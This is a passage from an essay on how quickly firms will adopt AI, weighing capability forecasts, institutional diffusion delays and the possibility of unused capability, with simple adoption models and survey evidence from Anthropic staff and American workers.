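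The comparison with hiring also leaves out that firms already know how to supervise, insure and dismiss a person, but are still working out how to do the equivalent for AI. Some delay would therefore probably remain even if AI gained the missing abilities tomorrow. Similarly, foreign doctors often have to requalify before they can treat patients, however good they are.

Patel has since changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, at least the better part of a decade away. In November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize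 problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 2026. He thinks AI research will go the same way because it also has results that a computer can measure.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He says GPT-6 can solve famous problems but can't be his video editor. He hasn't lowered his standard for what AI must be able to do, but he now expects AI to meet it sooner. On this view, today's modest adoption is almost no guide to adoption in 2030.

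How much a capability forecast matters for deployment depends on the model. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the contagion model, half of all firms use AI by December 2028 whichever forecast is right. In the threshold model, the difference between the forecasts could greatly affect how many jobs AI does. It matters less for the share of firms that use AI at all, because few firms need superintelligence for simple tasks such as sorting invoices.

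### Institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to take decades to spread. They argue that better methods and capabilities affect the economy only when people turn them into applications and work those into its productive sectors, and that each stage has its own speed limits. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the stages as invention of new methods, innovation in products, adoption by users, and diffusion, meaning changes to processes, organisations, laws and norms.

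We can write a simple version of this as a threshold model with a delay:

*A*(*t*) = *F*(*x*(*t* − *τ*))

If the delay *τ* is ten years, AI use in 2036 will reflect what AI could do in 2026, and a breakthrough next year will make little difference to most workplaces until the late 2030s.

Because this account treats "adoption" and "diffusion" as separate stages, it could still be right if the Census figure rose rapidly. Half of all firms could be using AI in 2028 while hardly any had reorganised their work around it. The evidence on depth of use is consistent with this so far, since most adopters use AI in only a few business functions and hours per user have been flat. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing quickly while most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they think most of the change in the labour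 market is probably still to come.

There is less evidence that safety concerns and rules slow adoption among ordinary firms. American firms that don't use AI mostly say it doesn't apply to their business, and no regulator stops a roofing company from using a chatbot to write adverts. Narayanan and Kapoor analyse highly consequential tasks, such as medical diagnosis, separately from less consequential ones, and safety explains slow use much better in the first group. If unsupervised AI were widely used for highly consequential tasks by 2030, that would be strong evidence against their view.

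A forecast of a long delay also assumes that deployment depends on existing firms changing. An insurer may need ten years to rebuild its claims department, but a new insurer could use AI to handle claims from the start and take the older firm's customers. The startups that learned how other firms had reorganised around AI responded quickly, though they are not typical firms. The licences and capital that a new insurer needs would still protect existing insurers for a time.

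In Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" account, researchers learn from real use, so slow adoption would also slow the improvement of AI. In the model, the growth of *x* would depend on *A*. Second Thoughts contrasts this account with *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Laboratories can make enormous progress without many customers, as they have in mathematics, at least where a computer can check the answer. Nobody can check an insurance claim that way, since the facts are often in dispute, so progress there may depend much more on deployment.

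### Useful AI that nobody uses

Alternatively, AI may already be able to do far more for firms than they use it for, in which case *F* − *A* would be large in the mixed model. People at AI companies are well placed to know whether this is true, since they use AI more than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in believing it and in having customers believe it.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The gap in expectations is wider. More than half of the staff think that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs.

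Anthropic's staff may save more time than ordinary workers because they know how to use AI. If so, ordinary workers could learn the same methods, and a lot of useful capability is going unused. But the staff may also have work that suits AI better, particularly programming. They may have better tools or fewer restrictions, or they may overestimate their savings, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Only the first explanation means that other firms are missing something they could have today. Comparing Anthropic's accountants and recruiters with those elsewhere would remove much of the difference in work.

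Among both the staff and the public surveyed, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in the two groups. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about what would follow if it could. But neither group was asked to predict how many firms would adopt AI, and a person can expect AI to be very capable and still expect slow deployment.

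In trials, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who used it, and startups found more uses for AI after seeing other firms' examples. These results are some independent evidence of unused capability, but neither setting was much like an ordinary firm.

The claim that capability lies unused is easier to test than the other two positions because the test doesn't require better AI or new institutions. An AI company could recruit a few thousand ordinary firms, give a randomly chosen half of them training and a year's free use, and let an outside researcher publish the results for both halves. If a lot of capability is going unused, many of the firms that received the offer should still be using AI heavily a year after the free use ends. A company confident of that result would have a good commercial reason to pay for the trial.
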